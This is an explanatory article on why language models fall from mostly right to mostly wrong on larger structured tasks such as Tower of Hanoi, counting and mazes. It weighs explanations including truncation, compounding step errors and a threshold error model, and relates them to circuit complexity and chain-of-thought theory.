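# Performance cliffs in language models on long structured problems: algorithmic complexity or output length?

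## What changes when a problem gets larger

Large language models often solve small versions of a structured task almost perfectly but fail on larger versions that follow the same rule. Researchers have seen this with puzzles, logical proofs, lists and counts, and they disagree about the cause. A larger problem may need an answer too long for the model to write out. It may also need more reasoning than the model can complete, or give the model more chances to make a mistake.

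Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested a simple case, counting. They showed models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were, making the row longer one letter at a time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (the current version is Fable 5.2) gave the exact number at almost every length up to about 317 letters. A little beyond that it was mostly wrong, although the letter and the question were the same and the answer was still a three-digit number. Among the 205 models tested, the median breaking point was 50 letters and the highest was 627. These figures exclude runs in which a cap on reply length explained the failure.

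A performance cliff is a fall from mostly right to mostly wrong answers over a narrow range of problem sizes. Problem size is the number an experimenter raises to make the task larger, such as the number of letters in a row, disks in a puzzle or cells in a grid. Some authors call the fall "accuracy collapse", a phrase that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used in *The Illusion of Thinking* for the failure of several models on long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on most of its tasks, performance stays fairly stable over a range of sizes, then drops rapidly past a threshold that differs from task to task.

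### How a model reads and writes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The model takes in the whole prompt and produces one token, then adds that token to the text and runs again to produce the next. It repeats this until it produces a marker that ends the reply or reaches a limit.

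Two features of this loop matter for long problems. First, each token the model writes stays in the text, and every later token depends on that text. The model can write a correction further on, but if the task requires an exact list of moves, a correction in the middle of the list comes too late. Second, each run through the network (a "forward pass") goes through a fixed number of layers, so the number of successive operations used to produce a token does not grow with the difficulty of the question.

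The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own reply. The output limit is the much smaller number of tokens it can write in one reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, current Claude models have a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 in a single request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and the same output limit for that model. These models can therefore accept a problem several times longer than any solution they could write in one reply. Researchers often set a lower output cap (Dai and Fan allowed 8,192 tokens), and a reply that reaches it is cut off there.

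Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It lets the model work around its fixed number of layers because, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains, the model can pass intermediate results through the written output instead of compressing them all into one forward pass. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, often out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for this text, which count against the same output budget as the answer. A model can use up that budget before it writes any visible text, so OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

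### Four quantities that grow together

Experimenters usually increase the problem size to make the reasoning harder, but this also tends to lengthen the input and output, and it gives the model more chances to make a mistake. It may also increase the serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each depends on the result of the previous one. The table shows how these quantities change with problem size in four simple tasks. It counts items and moves, not tokens, and its output column covers only the answer that the task requires.

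| Task | Input length | Output length | Serial depth | Chances to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with N disks | short, almost constant | 2^N − 1 moves | up to 2^N − 1, working move by move | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Reversing a list of n items | n | n | 1 | n items to place |
| Following d pointers through a table of n entries | n | 1 item | d | d look-ups, each among n entries |
| Counting n identical items | n | 1 number | n, counting one by one; about log₂ n, adding up subtotals in pairs | n items to include once each |

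Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length while the prompt hardly changes. Solving the puzzle takes 7 moves with 3 disks, 1,023 with 10 and 1,048,575 with 20. A graph that plots results against the number of disks can therefore make a gradual decline look sudden, because going from 8 disks to 10 lengthens the solution from 255 moves to 1,023.

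The depth of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, meaning how many steps must be worked out in sequence, depends on the method. A solver who derives each move from the current position has to take the moves in order, but a known formula gives the k-th move directly from the binary digits of k. The answer is very long either way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. A model that states a correct method for the puzzle and then puts a large disk on a small one at move 300 has failed at execution.

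Reversing a list separates length from serial depth more cleanly. The model writes the items in sequence, but each one depends only on its position in the input, not on working out another item. If a model can reverse 20 items but fails at 2,000, serial depth is a poor explanation for the failure.

In the pointer task, the prompt lists entries such as "K7 leads to Q2" and "Q2 leads to B9", and the model must say where one arrives after d steps from K7. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The answer is one item however long the chain is. The task is useful for telling explanations apart because the experimenter can vary the length of the chain and the length of the table independently.

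Counting a row of n letters is harder to classify because the depth depends on the method. Counting letter by letter makes the depth n, while splitting the row into parts and adding the subtotals makes it much smaller. But Dai and Fan point out that, because the letters are identical, a note made partway through cannot be matched to the letter the model had reached.

The output column understates how much reasoning models write. A model that follows 500 pointers by noting each stop produces at least 500 notes before its one-item answer. Chain of thought in effect replaces depth with length, so even a task with a short answer may reach the output limit.

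Proof depth and prompt length can increase together very closely. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if-then rules written in the programming language Prolog. They raised the depth of the proof from 0 to 22. Because every fact and rule in the prompt is used in the proof, the typical prompt also grew, from 133 tokens to about 62,000, and the correlation between prompt length and proof depth was 0.97. A regression attributed nearly all of the decline in performance to length. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not trust that result, because separating the effects of two such closely correlated quantities depends heavily on noise.

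### Five explanations and what they predict

An accuracy score does not show why a model failed. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists some possible reasons: the model may lack knowledge, misread the prompt, exhaust its context window or lose its place between steps. Five explanations account for most of the cliffs in structured tasks, and more than one may apply to the same task.

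**The reply ends too soon.** One way this can happen is truncation, where the provider's system cuts off the reply at a fixed token limit. The position of the cliff can then be calculated. If one Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens, a limit of 128,000 tokens leaves room for 12,800 moves, which is enough for 13 disks (8,191 moves) but not for 14 (16,383). Reasoning text would use some of those tokens and make the cliff appear at a smaller number of disks. If truncation is the cause, raising the limit should move the cliff by a predictable amount, and a compact answer, such as a short program that prints the moves, should remove it.

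With a soft limit, the model fails before it runs out of tokens. It produces its end marker early, perhaps after a partial list, or it continues and becomes unreliable. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a developer's reasoning budget as a target, not a strict cap, and says Claude may stop reasoning long before using it up. Raising the token limit should do little for a model that was not reaching it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports this kind of failure at its largest problem sizes, where outputs were often invalid or incomplete despite large token budgets.

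Logs usually show whether a reply was cut off or the model ended it. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the labels "max_tokens" and "model_context_window_exceeded" mark a reply that hit a limit, and "end_turn" marks one that the model ended itself. Chapra and colleagues use this kind of information to score truncated replies separately, as missing data rather than reasoning errors. But a log entry does not show why a reply ran long. In the Prolog study, the answer was a single digit, but the two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before giving it, even on problems that took only about 2,500 tokens to state. Several other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did answer, but on deep proofs they increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. Al-Negheimish and colleagues recorded falling accuracy in both cases. A larger token limit could help only with the Qwen3.5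 failures, and it might not help even there if the models used the extra tokens for more of the same aimless reasoning.

**The model writes long answers unreliably.** Serialisation means writing out a whole solution item by item. A model might have everything it needs to produce a list and still skip or repeat an entry. If so, failures should increase with the length of the answer even when the task needs no reasoning, and a question about a single item of the same solution should stay easy. Dai and Fan's copying task is a natural test. They asked two models to copy a row of letters, and both did so exactly up to a few hundred letters before they began making errors. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for models rewriting a text while replacing some of its words. The odds of losing the text grew roughly as its length to the power 3.5, so doubling the length multiplied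 the odds by about eleven. The share of words to replace also mattered, but the number of replacement rules did not when length and share were held fixed.

**The model misreads long input.** A model can misread input even when it fits in the context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". If misreading causes a cliff, adding entries to the pointer table should lower accuracy even when the chain to follow gets no longer, and cutting the table down to the relevant entries should raise it. A bigger output budget should help only to the extent that the model uses it to reread. Counting failures are probably partly due to misreading, since the median model in Dai and Fan's study lost count after filling 0.045% of its advertised window. But a model could also register every letter and still fail to keep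 the total.

**The problem needs too many dependent steps.** If this is the cause, accuracy should fall as the chain of pointers gets longer, even when the table and the length of the answer stay the same. The cliff should come early for a model that must answer at once, and much later for one that may write down intermediate results. Dai and Fan's results give some support to this second prediction. They had three models follow pointer chains and do similar tasks whose running value has a name that the model can write down and find again. The models handled loads up to several times the length at which they lost count. So a large number of dependent steps need not make a model fail if it can record them, though recording them uses tokens and therefore risks truncation.

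**Small errors add up.** On a task that requires every step to be correct, a model can go from mostly right to mostly wrong as the problem grows, even if no single step gets harder. Even if step accuracy, the chance of getting one step right, is high and stays constant, the chance of a run without errors shrinks with every added step. The horizon length is the number of steps at which that chance falls below a stated level, usually one half. If this explains the cliff, first errors should occur at the same rate early and late in a run, and a modest gain in step accuracy should move the cliff to much longer problems. Letting the model check and repair its work should also help.

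Unlike the other four explanations, this last one does not specify where the errors come from. Copying slips, misread table entries and wrong inferences can all accumulate. A drop in step accuracy as the problem grows would count against this explanation, because the steps themselves would then be getting harder and accumulation alone would not account for the cliff.

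## How small error rates can produce a sharp drop

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and that it never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of a run of n steps without an error is

success = p^n

At p = 0.999 the model makes one mistake per thousand steps on average, so it completes a thousand-step task only 37% of the time.

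Setting p^n equal to a chosen level s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon length is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula. With s at one half, the horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and about 6,930 at p = 0.9999. When p is this close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can go ten times as far. A test of single steps would hardly separate the last two of these models.

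The predicted drop depends on what counts as a step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against applying p^n to every token, because only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. If the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, as it may in an essay, success falls more slowly than p^n. In a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, the commas and brackets carry almost no risk, but every move requires choosing a disk and a peg, so the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to the number of moves.

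Both assumptions behind the formula are simplifications. A constant p looks reasonable when the model gets a fresh prompt for each step, since *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate on single Tower of Hanoi moves stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But Sinha and colleagues saw the error rate rise within one long run. A model can also notice a mistake and go back to fix it, but it may not. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

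### Tower of Hanoi with a constant error rate

The table applies p^n to Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 0.999 | Success at p = 0.9999 | Expected wrong moves at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 0.3 |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 81% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% | 4.1 |

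At p = 0.999, the model goes from solving three in four puzzles to solving almost none when the puzzle grows by four disks, even though no single move is harder. Adding a disk means solving the old puzzle twice, with one move in between, so each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring reduces a success rate of 0.97 only to 0.94, but it reduces 0.36 to 0.13.

Much of the steepness comes from plotting success against disks instead of moves. Against moves, p^n has no cliff. It shrinks by the same fraction with every move, so it falls fastest at the start. At p = 0.999, success drops from 90% at about 105 moves to 10% at about 2,300, a range of only about four and a half disks, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

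The fall from 90% to 10% takes about four and a half disks whatever the value of p. Cutting the error rate tenfold moves the cliff about 3.3 disks to the right but doesn't change the shape of the curve. This gives a rough test. If a model fell from 90% to 10% when a single disk was added, compounding at a constant error rate could not be the whole explanation.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule also makes the drop steep, because one wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong. At p = 0.999, the model gets 99.9% of its moves right in every row of the table, so a graph of the share of correct moves would be a flat line.

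In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the same argument about model size. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that if a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting an L-token answer exactly right is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes smoothly as p improves. A steady gain in p can therefore look like a sudden jump under exact-match scoring.

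Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact matching, larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was gradual. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, consistent with p^L, and this result carries over directly to problem size. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

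They did not claim that every jump is an artefact of scoring, and some apparently are not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams still turned sharply upward under continuous scores once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

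Exact matching makes sense for puzzles, because one illegal move makes a solution invalid. The sharp drop is therefore real for anyone who needs the answer. But it is weak evidence that the model has become worse at individual steps, which can only be determined by measuring step accuracy at several problem sizes.

### Exponential decay in mazes

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) measures how success falls with the number of steps in a task that involves little search. The prompt describes a maze as a list of sentences about which rooms connect, which doors are locked and where the keys are. The model must list every action needed to get one character to another, including detours to fetch keys, and it succeeds only if the list matches the correct path exactly. The benchmark controls the number of locked doors and the proportion of distracting facts separately, and labels each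 maze with L, the number of actions on its path.

In the main experiment, every maze had 40 × 40 rooms and two keys, with no distracting facts. The prompt should therefore have stayed about the same length as L increased, so longer input is unlikely to have caused the decline. The required answer grew with L, but even 300 actions take only about 2,000 tokens, and the models had the largest output limits available to them.

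Ramezanali and colleagues fitted the success rates with

success = exp(−L/L0)

where L0 is the path length at which success has dropped to about 37%. This is p^n in another notation. Since p^L = exp(L × ln p), L0 equals −1/ln(p), or roughly 1/(1 − p) when errors are rare. The fitted values ran from 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, down to 1.6 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. Taken at face value, they imply a step accuracy of 98.8% for the first model and 54% for the second. To get the horizon length at one half, multiply L0 by 0.69, which gives 59 actions and about one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released while the study was being finished, declined in the same way.

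The formula fits the data less closely than it appears to. Ramezanali and colleagues gave the most weight to points near a preliminary line on a logarithmic plot, which is a lenient test of whether the points form a straight line. In a separate experiment on the same kind of maze, with paths of 40 to 60 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the formula with L0 = 85.7 gives 50% to 63%.

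The position of the first mistake is stronger evidence against independent errors. If every step carried the same risk, a mistake at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-step problem and an 80-step one. Ramezanali and colleagues found that it was substantially more likely in the longer problem, so an approximately exponential curve did not mean that the steps failed independently at a fixed rate. They suggest that the complexity of the whole problem affects the model from the start.

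### Declines steeper than an exponential

Other tasks depart from p^n more clearly. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models repetitive tasks of adjustable length N. One was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were adding long integers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They rejected the exponential on all 19 combinations of model and task that they analysed. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems and then collapsed faster than p^N allows, at lengths between 7 and 344. (They put ten problems in each prompt, so the full reply was about ten times as long as N suggests.)

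Mixing easy and hard problems can't produce this shape. The average of several exponentials with different rates falls more slowly than a single exponential, because models fail the hard problems early and the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. So the average risk of error per step must have been higher in the longer problems. In letter replacement, a long chain of dependent steps can't explain the higher risk, since each output letter depends on one input letter.

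### A threshold model of errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason why accuracy might hold steady and then collapse. When a language model produces a token, its attention layers take a weighted sum of information from the earlier tokens. At each step of adding two long numbers, the model needs only one digit from each number and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the weights are slightly wrong, so each irrelevant token adds a little noise. The noise changes the output only when the total is large enough to make the model produce a different token.

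They make four assumptions.

1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes a mistake.
2. The model writes a wrong token exactly when its error vector, the difference between its internal result and the ideal one, is longer than a threshold τ.
3. The largest error vector in a run has q independent components. Over all possible inputs, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
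4. The variance grows with the size of the task, c, as v = σ²c^(2α), with α = 1.

Here c is the length of the list or number, or of the required output. The value of α depends on how the small errors combine. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and the total grows like the square root of c, so α = ½. If they point the same way, the total grows in proportion to c, so α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli argue that α = 1 is plausible when the text repeats a few symbols many times, because the same symbol may produce the same error each time.

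The formula for accuracy follows in two steps. A run is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². Dividing by v turns this sum into a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom, so accuracy is the probability that such a variable is below τ²/v. With r defined as qσ²/τ², this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity.

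The parameter r measures noise. The average squared length of the largest error is qσ²c², and rc² is that average divided by the squared threshold. The cliff lies near c = 1/√r, where this ratio reaches 1. The parameter q is meant to count the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For a given r, a larger q makes the cliff steeper, because a sum of many squares varies less around its average.

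With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula at r = 0.0001 with a p^c curve chosen to match it at c = 100.

| c | Threshold model | p^c |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Unlike p^c, the threshold model has a plateau before accuracy drops. The drop is then faster than that of p^c, but far beyond the cliff the threshold model declines more slowly. When c is large, the upper limit of the integral, y = q/(2rc²), is close to zero. Over such a short range e^(−t) is nearly 1, so the integral is about y^(q/2) / (q/2). Since y is proportional to 1/c², accuracy falls as c^(−q), or as c^(−αq) for general α. The table, where q = 2, matches this: doubling c from 1,000 to 2,000 divides accuracy by four. The main text of the paper gives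 an exponent twice as large, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with c^(−αq).

### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts in total and usually 200 per problem size. All three models date from 2025, so where their cliffs fall is mainly of historical interest. For each fitted r, the table gives 1/√r, the approximate problem size at which the model's cliff occurs. With the fitted values of q, accuracy at that size is between about 55% and 73%.

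| Task | c counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | items | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding | steps | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choosing non-adjacent items with the largest sum | items | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi, first c moves | moves | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Plain addition | digits | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Addition by a supplied method | digits | 24 | 32 | 21 |
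| Binary addition | digits | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplication by 7,869 | digits | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Reversing a list requires no chain of dependent steps, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance dropped sharply at about the same length on this task as on Tower of Hanoi, and at a shorter length than on repeated multiplication and addition. DeepSeek R1 did better on list reversal than on either of the other two tasks. The comparison is rough because a list item and a Tower of Hanoi move take different numbers of tokens, but it suggests that serial depth did not determine where Flash failed.

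The Tower of Hanoi test was designed so that models did not have to find a solution. The prompt supplied the algorithm: write the move number in binary, find the position of its lowest 1, and move the disk at that position in the list to the next peg in its cycle. Random labels on the disks made a memorised solution useless. Each prompt had 10 disks and asked for the first c moves, so only the length of the answer changed. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

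Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that Shojaee and colleagues saw accumulated random errors in this puzzle, not a collapse of reasoning. The design at least partly supports them, because a model that has the algorithm in its prompt and carries it out correctly for dozens of moves does not fail because it lacks a plan. But it still has to keep track of where each disk is, which some people would count as reasoning. Truncation can't explain much of the decline across the eight tasks, since Raju and Netrapalli could extract an answer from about 99% of the replies.

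The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where the errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would break their first assumption. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair and carry. With this prompt, Pro's results followed the curve, though the model did not necessarily add better. The new value of q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

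If stray attention causes the errors, labels that help the model find the right digits should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, in which a power of x marks each digit's place. The fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which moves the cliff from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash with this prompt outperformed Pro with the ordinary one. This is their most direct test of the mechanism, but the new prompt also divided the calculation into smaller written steps and told the model to check its conversions carefully. Either change could have helped without affecting attention.

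### What a good fit can establish

The formula has two adjustable parameters and follows 23 of 24 curves, which makes it a useful summary. It did not fit plain addition, so it is not flexible enough to fit every curve. But the fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because other mechanisms predict nearly the same curve.

Hou and colleagues found that four two-parameter formulas fit their data about equally well. They interpret their own formula using a model from the physics of magnets, in which errors at different positions influence one another, but they say the actual mechanism remains open. Raju and Netrapalli also tested two of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and both studies include integer addition.

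The value of α expresses whether the small errors reinforce or partly cancel one another, which is central to the theory, but the data do not determine it either. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = ½ and α = 1 fit equally well. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Even then, q ranges from 0.56 to 13.9 where the formula works, and on the task of repeated multiplication and addition it is 13.9 for Flash but 1.0 for Pro. If q counts plausible wrong tokens, it isn't obvious why two models from the same company should differ so much on the same task. The third assumption uses a normal distribution, also for simplicity, and a different distribution would give a different formula.

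More data of the same kind would not help much. The slowly falling tail distinguishes the threshold model most clearly from the alternatives, but it lies where language models almost always fail. In the example with q = 2, the threshold model predicts a success rate of 0.25% at c = 2,000, or one success in 400 attempts.

A better test would add irrelevant material while keeping the number of steps constant. This should cause more errors if attention noise accumulates, but make no difference if errors compound at a fixed accuracy per step. Ramezanali and colleagues ran a similar test by adding distracting facts to their mazes. With as many distracting facts as true ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from more than 70% to about 20% on paths of the same length. This suggests that step accuracy doesn't depend on the model alone. It is weaker evidence for attention noise, because the distractors included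 plausible but false connections between rooms, which a model could have read correctly and believed.

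## What complexity theory says about depth and reasoning tokens

The formulas above predict how often a model completes a given number of steps without a mistake. Computational complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. It helps explain which steps a language model can do inside the network before it writes anything, and how many tokens it needs for the rest.

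### One pass has a fixed depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it writes a token. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no layers.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the number of sequential steps in one pass through Google's Gemma 3 models. It counts elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For the 27-billion-parameter model and a text of T tokens, that chain has at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations. The logarithm appears because attention sums over T tokens, and summing in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Going from about 1,000 tokens to the model's maximum of about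 131,000 raises the bound by only about 1%.

Newer models are not much deeper. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 on the depth of Gemma 4 26B at 256,000 tokens, using an automated method that tends to overestimate. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that a related measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open-weight models. None of these figures is a count of reasoning steps, since even a simple inference may take many additions and multiplications.

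### The circuit class TC0

Theorists compare a single pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs.

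*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. They showed that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Multiplying long numbers is in TC0, so a need for more than constant circuit depth can't explain the multiplication cliffs that Raju and Netrapalli measured at 7 to 11 digits.

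Tracking a series of shuffles is probably too deep. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges all five. It is easy to find the final order by following the instructions in turn. Repeatedly merging neighbouring instructions in pairs also works, and takes about log₂ n rounds. Nobody knows how to do it in a constant number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible, though this is unproven.

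Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing one of five positions. With a chain that recorded the order after each instruction, even networks with few layers learned the task.

He and colleagues ran similar experiments with sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Networks that wrote a chain solved sequences of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the chain was erased before they answered. Networks trained to answer at once did well up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers, and then collapsed. These results directly demonstrate that limited depth can cause a performance cliff. But the networks were tiny, and the task was chosen because theory predicted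 the result.

### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it can write T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which the network computes by looking up the gate's two inputs among the earlier values and combining them. That token goes back in at the first layer, so the network can use its full depth again to compute the next gate.

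*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of reasoning tokens. The table gives the main results for an input of length n.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 | Multiplying long numbers |
| About log n | Slightly more at best | None known |
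| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input | Tracking the five cups |
| About n² | Also some searches through networks of links | Deciding whether one node leads to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Deciding what follows from simple if-then rules |

Li and colleagues' proofs show why a very short chain adds so little. A chain of log₂ n binary tokens has only n possible contents, so a wide, shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one instead of generating the tokens in order.

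The results about what transformers can't do hold for any weights, but some depend on unproven conjectures like the one about the cups. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. The proofs set the weights by hand and don't imply that training would find the same solution. They also assume that the network never makes a mistake and has no output limit beyond the number of tokens in the theorem.

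The idealised networks differ from real ones in other ways. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the length of the text. For their positive results, they also change how the network normalises its internal values and use a form of attention that weights some tokens equally and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues keep precision constant, which is closer to the 16-bit or 32-bit numbers in real systems, but allow a different network for every input length. Constant precision limits counting so much that a single pass can't even determine whether a sufficiently long row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

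### How much information must pass through

Circuit depth doesn't measure how well a model can gather information from a long input. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues study that ability in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026) using the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), an abstract model of how a transformer produces one token.

The idea is to cut the input at some point into a first part and a second part. Transformers process earlier tokens without access to later ones, so whatever the network works out about the first part can't depend on the second. A BAPO therefore receives only two things from the first part:

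- a summary of a bits, computed without knowledge of the second part
- up to b individual tokens, which it can choose in light of the second part.

It also has the whole second part and must give the right answer wherever the input is cut. A problem is BAPO-easy if some constants a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

Finding out whether a row of bits has an odd number of ones is easy, because a one-bit summary will do. Looking up the item at a given position takes no summary at all, just one token. Three problems that turn out to be hard are:

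- **majority**: does a row of bits contain more ones than zeros?
- **triplet matching**: do any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to zero, in arithmetic modulo m?
- **reachability**: can one get from one node to another by following the links in a list?

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that for each of these problems, a BAPO that writes a chain of thought needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the input length.

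The argument for majority begins with a single step. Among 2^a + 1 versions of the first part, each with a different number of ones, two must share a summary, because an a-bit summary has only 2^a possible values. Some second part then produces a majority of ones when combined with one of these versions but not the other.

The BAPO might still distinguish the two versions by attending to tokens where they differ. To prevent this, the proof adds an equal number of extra zeros and ones, the same in every version, at the positions the BAPO would attend to first. The BAPO then has the same summary, the same tokens and the same second part in both cases, so it must give the same answer to both, and one of those answers is wrong.

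Each step in a chain of thought gives the BAPO another chance to read the input, so the proof needs a number of decoys proportional to the number of steps. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, a long enough input has room for all the decoys. The BAPO then writes the same first token in both cases, hence the same second token, and so on until it gives the same answer.

Some hard problems need far fewer tokens. Following k pointers through a table of n entries is BAPO-hard when k grows with n, but a model can solve it in k tokens by writing down each entry it reaches, whatever the size of the table.

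### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues gave the three hard problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is current. They used 500 instances of each problem at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. In the majority instances, the numbers of 0s and 1s differed by one, the smallest possible margin.

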